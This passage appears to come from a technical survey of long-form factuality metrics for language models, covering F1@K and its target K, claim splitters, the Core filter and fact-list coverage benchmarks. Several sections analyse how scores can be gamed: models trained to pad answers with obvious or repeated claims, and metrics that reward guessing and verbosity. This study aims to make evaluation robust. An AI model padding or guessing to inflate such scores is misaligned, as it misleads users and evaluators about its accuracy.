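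Any claim that the search results do not fully support counts as unsupported, whether they contradict it or leave it undecided. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand against the search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided. Under F1@K, a true claim that cannot be confirmed through Google lowers precision and adds nothing to coverage.

The benchmark covers eight kinds of request, with 50 prompts for each. For every kind, K is the median number of claims that VeriScore extracted from the tested models' answers:

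| Source of requests | What the model writes | K |
|---|---|---:|
| LongFact | Explanations of objects and concepts | 32 |
| Biography | Lives of people from FActScore's set | 26 |
| FreshBooks | Continuations of passages from recent non-fiction | 24 |
| ELI5 | Answers to lay questions from a Reddit forum | 21 |
| AskHistorians | Answers to history questions from Reddit | 21 |
| ShareGPT | Replies to requests that people had put to ChatGPT | 11 |
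| FreshQA | Answers to questions that mostly need a short reply | 4 |
| WritingPrompts | Fiction | 1 |

Song and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and averaged each model's scores over the first six rows. They left out FreshQA, which mostly calls for short answers, and WritingPrompts, which does not ask for facts. GPT-4o came first with 66.5 out of 100. Mixtral 8x22B was the best model with public weights, at 58.5.

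The LongFact results show how far coverage can move a model up or down. These are four of the 16:

| Model | Sentences per answer | Precision | Coverage | F1@32 | Rank by precision | Rank by F1@32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 86.7 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.9 | 87.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 22.1 | 64.4 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 16 | 12 |
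| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 10.2 | 90.8 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 1 | 13 |

Of all 16 models, the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest precision and Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, had the lowest, yet Qwen scored higher on F1@32. The averages imply that a Qwen answer had very roughly 25 supported and 14 unsupported claims, and a GPT-3.5 answer 18 and 2. To prefer the Qwen answer, with its seven extra supported claims and twelve extra unsupported ones, someone would have to value a supported claim nearly twice as much as they minded an unsupported one.

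The two versions of GPT-3.5 make a cleaner comparison because they are closely related. The later one was slightly more precise on LongFact and clearly more precise on biographies (54.1% against 43.9%), but it averaged 43.5 over all six kinds of request, compared with 56.0 for the older one. Song and colleagues attribute this to its shorter answers. They say that F1@K favours longer outputs and that it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

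### Where the target comes from

Taking K from the tested models has a consequence that is easy to miss in the formula. Below the target, F1@K can also be written as

precision × 2*T* / (*T* + *K*)

The second factor depends only on the number of claims in the answer. It is 1 when the answer has K claims, two thirds when it has half as many, and above 1 when it has more than K. If K is the median number of claims, an answer with that many gets a score equal to its precision. Shorter answers score below their precision, and longer ones score above it until they reach K supported claims.

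Both effects appear in the biographies. Only 11.4% of the claims in Qwen1.5-1.8B's biographies were supported, yet the model scored 14.1. For the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 54.1% of claims were supported, but the score was 38.1. By the published averages, a Qwen biography contained about 5 supported claims and 37 unsupported ones, so its length probably did little for a reader.

If K is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, the standard for a complete answer depends on how much those models write, not on how much a reader wants to know. Suppose a model gives 20 claims, 16 of them supported. If the other models also write about 20, K is 20 and the answer scores 0.80. If next year's models write 40, K rises to 40 and the same answer scores 0.53. A developer can respond by making the model write more, but if other developers do the same, the median rises again.

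A fixed K at least keeps scores comparable over time. Before comparing the five training methods, Amatya and colleagues set K to 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact, the medians of an earlier pool of answers. They found that the choice of K changed their results more than any training method did.

Papers disagree on the target number of facts, K, even for the same set of questions. On LongFact, Song and colleagues use 32, Li and colleagues use 64 and Huang and Chen use 100. Part of the gap between 32 and 100 can be explained by how Huang and Chen ran their test. They asked the models for as many details and examples as possible, and they split the answers in the manner of SAFE, which produces more claims from the same text. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE extracted four claims from one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home: that it is a place, that it is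 a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A target chosen for one claim splitter therefore means little with another. But Li and colleagues use VeriScore's procedure, as Song and colleagues do, so a difference in splitting method doesn't explain why their K is 64 rather than 32.

The choice of the target number, K, can decide which of two models looks more factual. In Huang and Chen's results, OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 131.6 claims per answer with a precision of 66.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 52.4 with a precision of 89.25%. OLMo scored higher on F1@100, with 75.42 against 61.59, but the average claim counts and precision imply that GPT-3.5 would have led at any K below about 65. OLMo gave about 41 more supported claims per answer and 38 more unsupported ones. A reader who minds an error noticeably more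 than they value a correct claim would therefore be better off with GPT-3.5.

Papers also disagree about what K means. Li and colleagues describe it as the number of supported facts a user wants, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) as the expected number of correct claims for the domain. *FactReasoner* (2025) defines it only by its role in the score, as the number of supported claims needed for full recall. The median number of claims in models' answers doesn't directly measure any of these. It includes unsupported claims, but only supported ones count toward reaching K. No model in Song and colleagues' comparison had a precision above 54.1% on biographies, so an answer with the median number of claims would be expected to get little more than halfway to the target.

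Chen and colleagues object to using a target number at all. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" that does not reflect how many claims a good answer should contain, and they prefer to report the number of supported claims directly, next to precision. They add that dividing by K can give a recall above 1. The formula Song and colleagues print avoids this by capping coverage at 1, but with the cap, an answer with 200 supported claims gets the same coverage as one with 32 when K is 32.

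Their main objection is sound, and reporting the two numbers separately is more transparent than giving a single score at one K, because readers can decide for themselves how bad an error is. But precision and detail level often rank models differently, as they do for A, B and C, so someone who has to choose a single ranking still needs a way to combine them. A raw count also doesn't show whether fifty claims are too few or far too many for the question. If a benchmark publishes *S* and *T* for every answer, readers can compare the two numbers separately or compute F1@K for whatever K they think right and see whether the ranking changes.

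### One target for every question

Even a well-chosen K is the same for every question in a set, though some questions have far more relevant facts than others. Suppose K is 24 and a question about a long-serving head of state has 300 relevant facts. An answer with 24 true claims scores 1.00, even though it covers only 8% of those facts and its claims may be the 24 easiest. A 25th claim cannot raise the score and will lower it if wrong, so the model has a reason to leave out further detail, which K was meant to encourage.

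The incentive to guess is strongest on questions with the fewest relevant facts. If a question about a minor treaty has only three relevant facts (who signed it, when and where), a complete and correct answer scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 24), or 0.22. By the half-score rule, adding any claim with more than an 11% chance of being true would raise the expected score.

Hard questions have the same effect as narrow ones, because the lower an answer's score, the less likely a claim has to be true to be worth adding. Li and colleagues apply their target of 64 to LongFact and to Factory, a set of deliberately difficult questions. The version of Qwen2.5-14B they started from had a precision of about 30% on Factory and an F1@64 of 0.262. Adding a guess with a 14% chance of being true would be expected to raise the score of an answer at that level. F1@K therefore rewards a model for guessing more on questions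 it answers poorly, where people would want it to be more careful.

On FreshQA, K is only 4, but a reply with one correct claim still scores just 0.40. Claude 3 Haiku came first with 77.9, and GPT-4o scored 58.2. Song and colleagues read the claims and found that GPT-4o tended to answer the question and stop, averaging 3.39 claims, while Haiku averaged 5.5 and included more background. Across all claims, 74.7% of GPT-4o's were supported, compared with 72.7% of Haiku's. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap in scores, since Haiku's precision was higher when averaged answer by answer (75.3% against 67.9%). But a direct answer to a simple question shouldn't lose points for leaving out background nobody requested.

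With a fixed K, a model that has already given all three facts about the treaty still needs 21 more claims to reach the target, and it can add them at almost no risk by repeating itself, stating the obvious or changing the subject. VeriScore uses a separate K for each kind of request, which helps only to the extent that requests of the same kind are alike. *VeriFact* (2025) instead takes the target from a list of facts relevant to each question.

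## Removing repeated and obvious claims

A supported claim counts the same towards precision and F1@K whether or not it tells the reader anything. A model can therefore raise both scores with padding, such as claims that repeat an earlier one or that are true of everybody. Suppose the model that wrote answer B adds 40 claims like "she was a person", "she had a name" and "she was alive for a time":

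| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| B plus 40 obvious claims | 70 | 64 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The reader learns nothing from the additions, and the six errors remain. But B's precision rises by 11 points, and its F1@64 score goes from well below C's to far above it.

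Adding obvious claims raises the precision of any answer that contains errors, because they are more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. An answer without errors already has perfect precision, but padding can still raise its coverage. Answer A has five true claims, so adding 59 obvious true ones would give it a perfect F1@64. An eligibility check won't necessarily catch the padding, because a padded biography still answers the request.

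### Models trained to write padding

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much padding can raise scores. An ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5% for precision, while a text that only repeated in different words that he plays football scored 100%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct (a small open model) and GPT-2 (a much weaker model from 2019), to produce padding when given a normal request for a biography. They wrote examples about five people by hand, had Mistral produce more in the same style, and trained one version of each model on obvious text and another on repetitive text. The obvious examples include the facts that a person breathes, has a name and has weight. One repetitive example says in 20 different ways that Emmett Skilton comes from New Zealand.

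On biographies of 112 people, ordinary Mistral answers scored 54.0% on FActScore. The Mistral version trained on obvious text scored 83.0%, and the one trained on repetitive text scored 78.0%. GPT-2 stores far less factual knowledge than Mistral, but with obvious text it scored 82.2%, 28 points above Mistral's ordinary answers, because obvious claims, such as that a person exists, require no information about the person.

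GPT-2 scored only 35.4% with repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition helps only a model that can state at least one true fact to repeat. Each rewording of a false claim adds another error. *MedScore* (2025), which evaluates medical answers, likewise warns that repeated claims can artificially raise or lower a score.

Jiang and colleagues trained these models to pad, so the results show how badly the score can fail, not how often ordinary models exploit it. Their next test was closer to something a reader might meet, a biography in which padding makes up for errors. They took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, and had GPT-4o merge the claims into new biographies. They then added sentences from the models they had trained:

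| Biography | FActScore, obvious sentences added | FActScore, repetitive sentences added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Corrupted, nothing added | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Corrupted, 2 sentences added | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Corrupted, 6 sentences added | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Corrupted, 8 sentences added | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Corrupted, 10 sentences added | 57.0% | 56.2% |

Adding six obvious sentences or eight repetitive ones was enough to make the corrupted biographies score higher than the originals. The padding had to close a gap of only 6.3 points, which is surprisingly small given that half the true claims had become false. The gap was probably small because the corrupted versions were rebuilt only from supported claims, which left out the originals' own errors. Enough true sentences can close a gap of any size, though a larger gap would take more of them.

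### How Core selects claims

Jiang and colleagues propose a filter called Core, which runs after the splitter and before the checker. It keeps a set of informative claims that don't overlap, and the checker looks only at those. It works with any splitter and has four steps:

1. **Weigh each claim by how surprising it is.** For biographies, Core starts from nine statements that could fit almost anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A language model estimates how likely the claim is to be true given each statement. The weight is −log *q*, where *q* is the highest of these probabilities. A second model identifies claims that simply follow from one of the nine statements, and Core never selects those.
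2. **Find overlapping pairs.** An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, compares every claim with every other. If either claim in a pair follows from the other, Core can keep at most one of them.
3. **Find claims that the splitter made up.** The entailment model also compares each claim with the passage it came from. A minimum share of the claims that Core keeps must follow from their passages.
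4. **Choose the best set.** Core picks the claims with the highest total weight that satisfy these conditions.

In the last step, Core chooses which claims to keep by solving an integer programming problem, in which the variables must be whole numbers. The variable *x*ᵢ is 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *w*ᵢ is the claim's weight. Core maximises the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ while requiring *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every overlapping pair *i* and *j*, so it keeps at most one claim from each pair.

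Take an invented biography of Ada Novak, a Slovak chemist, which wrongly calls her Czech. A splitter returns five claims:

| Claim | *q* | Weight | Checker's verdict | Core's decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Novak was a person | 1 | 0 | Supported | Drop |
| Novak worked in chemistry | 0.03 | 3.5 | Supported | Drop |
| Novak was a chemist | 0.02 | 3.9 | Supported | Drop |
| Novak was a Czech chemist | 0.001 | 6.9 | Unsupported | Keep |
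| Novak was born in 1931 | 0.01 | 4.6 | Supported | Keep |

Without Core, four of the five claims are supported and precision is 0.80. Core drops "Novak was a person" as obvious. It can keep only one of the three claims about chemistry, because a Czech chemist is a chemist and a chemist works in chemistry. The total weight, including the year of birth, is 8.1 with "worked in chemistry", 8.5 with "was a chemist" and 11.5 with "was a Czech chemist". Core therefore keeps "was a Czech chemist" and the year of birth, and precision falls to 0.50.

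This result is harsh because the biography was right that Novak was a chemist. It would be milder if the splitter had also returned "Novak was Czech" as a separate claim. With a *q* of 0.04, that claim would have a weight of 3.2. Together with "Novak was a chemist", it would outweigh "was a Czech chemist" by 7.1 to 6.9, so Core would keep the two separate claims and precision would be 0.67. In general, Core keeps a combined claim instead of its parts when the probability of the combined claim is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities.

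This preference prevents a model from getting partial credit by listing every possibility. Suppose a model answers that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the splitter returns the combined claim along with "heads" and "tails" separately. The combined claim has a very high weight because it is nearly impossible. Core therefore keeps it and drops the other two, and the answer scores zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested Core with three scoring methods and four subjects. One of the methods was FActScore with a different splitter, from Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, which cuts sentences into smaller claims. Each cell shows precision in percent without Core and then with it:

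| Subject and method | Ordinary Mistral | Mistral, obvious | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, obvious | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
| Biographies, FActScore with smaller claims | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.16 | 40.5 → 7.32 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
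| Culture, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

Without Core, at least one padded version scored higher than the ordinary answers in every row, whereas the ordinary answers always scored highest with Core. With Core, the corrupted biographies also scored below the originals, at 41.0% with no padding and 42.2% with ten obvious sentences, compared with 49.6% for the originals.

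### Where Core falls short

Core works less well against obvious text when the splitter makes smaller claims. With those, Mistral's obvious biographies scored 43.6%, less than five points below its ordinary ones. This may be because Core uses the weights only to choose claims, then counts every claim it keeps equally. "Novak went to school" doesn't follow from any of the nine statements, so it has a small positive weight, and Core will keep it unless it overlaps with a more surprising claim. A model could therefore still raise its precision by making many different bland claims. Using the weights in the final score too would reduce that gain.

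Core also measures how surprising a claim is, not how important it is. "Novak owned eleven umbrellas" would get a high weight because it would be true of very few people, though hardly any reader would want to know it. What counts as obvious also depends on the list of statements, and a person or a language model has to write a new list for each subject.

The rule against overlap has two gaps. It compares claims only in pairs, so it would allow a person's year of birth, year of death and approximate age at death, even though the age follows from the two dates together. It also forbids only claims that imply each other, so contradictory claims are allowed. If an answer gives Novak's birthplace as Brno in one sentence and Košice in another, Core can keep both claims, and the model gets one out of two right. The coin example has a different result only because the splitter returned the combined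 claim.

Core's scores depend on the entailment model's judgements. Jiang and colleagues tried three such models on ordinary Mistral biographies, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. This suggests that the choice of model matters little for normal text, but it doesn't show whether the models can handle text written to fool them. Jiang and colleagues warn that Core cannot guarantee protection against every trick.

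Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, usually by less than six points but by 12 in medicine, from 83.4% to 71.3%. If these scores were the precision of one large pool of medical claims, Core would have to discard at least 42% of the pool to lower precision that much, even if every discarded claim was supported. The same calculation gives about 9% for the biographies scored with FActScore. Medical answers may well contain that many repeated or obvious claims, such as reminders to see a doctor, but Core may also have discarded useful advice. Jiang and colleagues judged Core by how it changed scores and didn't have people review the discarded claims, so their results can't show whether those claims were useful.

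They also measured only precision. Running Core before F1@64 should remove B's padding and return its score to about 0.51. But Core would also shorten the claim lists of honest answers, so a designer who adds it to an existing benchmark should lower K too.

### How the splitter changes the score

Splitting an answer into claims can create repetition that isn't in the answer's text. In SAFE's four claims about Longwood House, for example, each claim after the first repeats the one before it and adds a detail. If the house is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, the answer gets credit four times for a single piece of information. If it is a Napoleonic museum but not one of the best, the answer still gets two of four claims right, whereas it would get none out of one if the splitter had kept the statement whole. Song and colleagues also found that SAFE added padding of its own by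 extracting the claim "3.2 is a number".

The splitter VeriScore keeps an event's details in the same claim. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim, and it counts as unsupported if the year is wrong. This avoids crediting an answer several times for the founding of NVIDIA, but one wrong detail lowers the score as much as inventing the whole event.

Splitting a sentence more finely also changes how much each part counts toward a score. Wanner and colleagues split a GPT-4 sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death by hand into 15 claims. Six cover the fact, date and place of his death. The other nine come from stock praise about a rich legacy of suspenseful and thrilling films that captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers. If a checker accepts such praise, it would count for more than the details of his death.

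To measure the effect on scores, Wanner and colleagues ran seven splitting methods on the same biographies, written by 12 models about 500 people. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method that used grammatical analysis and often produced faulty claims, such as "Rights are civil". About 14% of its claims did not follow from the original sentence. The other six methods gave scores between 33.0% and 35.3%.

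Precision averaged 33.0% with both the splitter that made the fewest claims and the one that made the most, so it can stay much the same when the number of claims doubles. The choice of splitter can still change a close ranking. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT 46.9% to 43.6% with FActScore's splitter, but lost 42.8% to 43.2% with the splitter that made the fewest claims.

F1@K is much more sensitive to how finely the splitter divides the text, because it compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target. GPT-4's biographies averaged 36.2 claims with a precision of 54.8% under the coarsest splitter, and 77.7 claims with a precision of 51.1% under the finest. By those averages, the same text would have an F1@64 of roughly 0.40 with the coarsest splitter and 0.56 with the finest, so a developer could gain about 16 points by changing only the splitter.

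The problem has not gone away with newer splitters. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compared three on 157 ChatGPT biographies and 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact questions. RefChecker, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, was one. VeriScore was another. The third was their own method, TriQua, which writes a core statement and attaches details such as dates as separate qualifiers. The totals come to these averages per answer:

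| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims per LongFact answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| RefChecker | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| VeriScore | 22.7 | 53.4 |
| TriQua | 22.7 | 50.2 |

The splitters extract nearly the same number of claims from biographies, but on LongFact, where answers explain concepts as well as listing facts about people, VeriScore extracts twice as many as RefChecker. Similar counts on biographies are therefore a poor reason to use the same K with both splitters on other kinds of question. TriQua's score counts core statements and qualifiers separately, which gives the average LongFact answer 76 units before repeats are removed. A K of 64 would be easier to reach with these units than with VeriScore's claims, and far easier than with RefChecker's.

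TriQua gives partial credit, so if an answer has the right population for France but the wrong year, the population still counts as supported. But attaching the same detail to several statements can create new repeats. For example, TriQua may break down a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians by attaching "played for Corinthians" to each trophy, which makes four units out of three facts. The score therefore counts identical units only once.

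Liu and colleagues tested removing repeats and giving partial credit by comparing TriQua's scores with human scores for the 157 biographies, using five different language models to run the method. Removing repeats brought the scores closer to the human ones every time, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on average. Partial credit helped more, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The small gain from removing repeats is unsurprising, because the biographies were not deliberately padded. The human scores also counted atomic facts, which probably favours a method that counts small units.

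Evaluators also choose how much context to put back into a claim, for example by replacing "he" with a name. *DnDScore* (2024) tested several ways of combining splitting with this rewriting. The average score was 61.51% with the most favourable combination and 51.60% with another, a difference larger than the gap between many competing models.

When Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to split the same answers into claims twice, it returned identical lists for fewer than half of them. In one biography, it also counted twice the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, because one copy had "an" where the other had "a". In another, it counted the bare titles of songs by Mindy Smith as supported claims, so a model could raise its total by listing song titles. In their sample of 300 extracted claims, two people independently judged that the same 24 weren't claims.

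Wanner and colleagues rate splitters by the average number of claims that follow from the original sentence. This rewards finding everything the sentence contains, but it would also reward returning every fact in four different wordings. *DecMetrics* (2025) instead includes a measure of completeness, the estimated probability that the original statement follows from all its claims taken together. Once the claims cover the whole statement, repeating them should add little to this score. A splitter still needs a separate test for overlap, such as counting how many claims Core's pairwise comparison would remove from answers that people have judged free of repetition.

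## Checking answers against a list of expected facts

A benchmark can measure coverage directly if someone first lists the facts that a complete answer should contain. The simplest score is the share of those facts that appears in the answer. The target then varies with the question, unlike the fixed K in F1@K, and a model gains nothing by repeating itself or stating obvious facts that aren't on the list. The score also falls when an answer leaves out something important. Dejl, Barry and colleagues argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that such omissions can do as much harm as false statements in sensitive areas.

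*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to a 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems, which listed useful pieces of information for each question and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". Language models can now write the lists and look for each item in an answer, which makes the method practical for thousands of questions.

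### Where the list comes from

A list can start from the question alone. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, describe a framework called ICAT that lists aspects of a topic instead of individual facts. For a question about the health effects of coffee, the aspects might include alertness, anxiety and sleep. People can write them, or a language model can propose up to ten after reading the question. An aspect counts as covered only if a supported claim addresses it. With precision *P* and coverage *C*, the final score is

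(1 + β²)*PC* / (β²*P* + *C*)

where β is 1 by default, which gives the harmonic mean, and a larger β gives coverage more weight.

ICAT lowers the score of an answer that describes coffee's benefits and ignores its risks, even if every sentence is true. But one true sentence on each aspect is enough for full marks, so a single sentence about sleep scores the same as a thorough paragraph.

*VeriFact* builds much more detailed lists from existing answers. For 649 requests that people had put to chatbots, it pools the supported facts from four models' answers, about 71 per request. For 447 questions from Reddit forums, it uses the facts in upvoted human answers, about 64 per question.

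GPT-4o covered 77.1% of the facts on the lists made from four models' answers, including its own, but only 16.5% on the lists made from people's answers. Mistral-123B, which contributed to neither set of lists, covered 67.3% and 16.6%. GPT-4o's ten-point lead disappeared on the second set, which suggests that it had partly been matching its own earlier answers on the first, although the two sets also use different questions. *VeriFact* marks the contributing models' scores as possibly inflated.

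The low scores on the Reddit lists are harder to interpret. It would help to score one upvoted answer against a list made from the others. If it also covered about 17% of the list, the models would be doing as well as the people who wrote the answers.

Making the list by pooling verbose models' answers also rewards verbosity. A concise answer can't contain everything in four long ones, so it gets a low score even if it tells readers all they need. Setting K to the median number of claims has much the same effect.

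### Lists built from retrieved sources

Jafari and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their facts from outside sources. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Retrieve passages about the question from Wikipedia or the web.
2. Use VeriScore's extraction method to turn the passages into short facts.
3. Group near-duplicates and keep one fact from each group.
4. Have a language model rate the importance of each remaining fact.

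Another language model then decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact. The lists are short, averaging 11.4 facts for biographies, 7.4 for LongFact and 10.2 for LongForm, a set of requests that a language model wrote to match existing documents. These are the results when every fact counts equally, with precision first and coverage second, in percent:

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
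|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on coverage. This holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six have higher coverage than precision.

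Coverage also depends on which facts are on the list, so the comparison is less meaningful than it looks. Adding ten obscure facts to every list would lower coverage even if the answers stayed the same. Gemini's biographies contained about 35 claims on average but covered only about one of the 11 listed facts. The instructions for extracting facts may be partly responsible, since they call for "new insights or something unusual about the topic" and exclude general statements that apply to many things. This keeps padding off the list but may also fill it with facts that a good biography would leave out.

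### Weighting facts by importance

With equal weights, a model gets as much credit for a chemist's hobby as for her main discovery. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. When both count equally, the fact's importance is

(relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

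which ranges from 0 to 2. Weighted coverage is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of the whole list.

Suppose a list for Ada Novak, the invented chemist, has ten facts. A short biography concentrates on her work, while a long one gives many details of her life but leaves out her main invention:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Short answer | Long answer |
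|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Was a Slovak chemist | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Invented a cheap filter for drinking water | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes | No |
| Her filter came into use in 40 countries | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | Yes | No |
| Was born in Košice in 1931 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Ran a laboratory in Bratislava | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | No | Yes |
| Studied in Prague | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Married a physicist | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
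| Won a regional medal in 1974 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Had two brothers | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Played the cello | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No | Yes |

Without weights, the short answer covers 0.40 of the list and the long one 0.80. With weights, the scores are 0.62 and 0.67, so the long answer loses most of its lead.

The ranking now depends on small differences in judgement. If the rater had given the laboratory and the studies in Prague one point less on both scales, the short answer would lead by 0.68 to 0.63. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about how important a chemist's education is to her biography. The salience and relevance ratings also overlap, because the instructions describe salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to relevance.

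Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few highest-rated facts more reliably than the whole list. This is reassuring for readers who want only the main points, but a single unweighted coverage score would not show it.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues tested whether importance labels help a score detect serious omissions. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then had it remove or falsify the most important piece of information in every answer. Some questions had a single correct answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, and others were open-ended, such as requests for a biography. A language model made the lists from source documents and labelled each item vital or okay. Coverage, in percent, came out as follows:

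| Questions | Items counted | Original answer | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single answer | All | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Single answer | Vital only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | All | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

On questions with a single answer, removing the key information cut coverage by 31% when all items counted and by 48% when only vital items did. On open-ended questions, which long-form benchmarks typically use, the cuts were 24% and 27%, so labeling items by importance made little difference.

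The reason is probably that nobody has settled which facts matter most in a biography. The lists for open-ended questions averaged 24.2 items, 9.8 of them vital. Even the single-answer questions averaged 3.1 vital items, and 54% of the original answers to them lacked at least one. It seems more likely that too many items were labelled vital than that GPT-4o left out something essential more than half the time. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues say it is "not entirely clear where the weight values come from", and suggest that the weights may depend on the topic and on what users prefer.

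### Order, groups and open-ended sets

A list of separate facts can't capture some requirements, however well the facts are weighted. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. An account of how an invention developed can describe every step correctly but in the wrong order. *VeriFact* removed requests with many acceptable answers, such as one for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo.

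Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, wanted to keep such questions. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. For each question, the requirements can take five forms:

- a single fact
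- a strict list, such as the core ingredients, where an answer needs every item
- a flexible list, where an answer needs enough of the options but no particular one
- a process, whose steps must come in the right order
- a relationship, such as how one option compares with another

Fixed rules then turn the requirements into simple checks, because language models judge simple checks more consistently than complex ones. Each question has an average of 15.2 checks. A flexible list of seven dishes can become one critical check for naming at least two, plus a less important check for each dish. A process becomes one check for each step and another for the order. Almost all the questions (98%) had at least one requirement that was more than a single fact, and 86% had a flexible list.

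A language model judges whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with those four results, the score is

(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

GAMUT scores critical, valuable and background checks separately, then combines the three scores with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so background checks can't outweigh the critical ones, however many a question has.

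The penalty for contradictions discourages guessing. Suppose an answer meets three of six critical checks and misses the other three, for a score of 0.50. A correct guess on one of the missing items would raise the score to 0.67, and a guess that contradicts the check would lower it to 0.14. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 68%. Under F1@K, a model that hasn't reached the target never needs more than a 50% chance of being right for a guess to help.

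Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues tested 14 models, and these five show the range:

| Model | Score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

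Omissions were far more common than contradictions for every model, but contradictions still affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher, because it contradicted fewer checks and did better on the critical ones.

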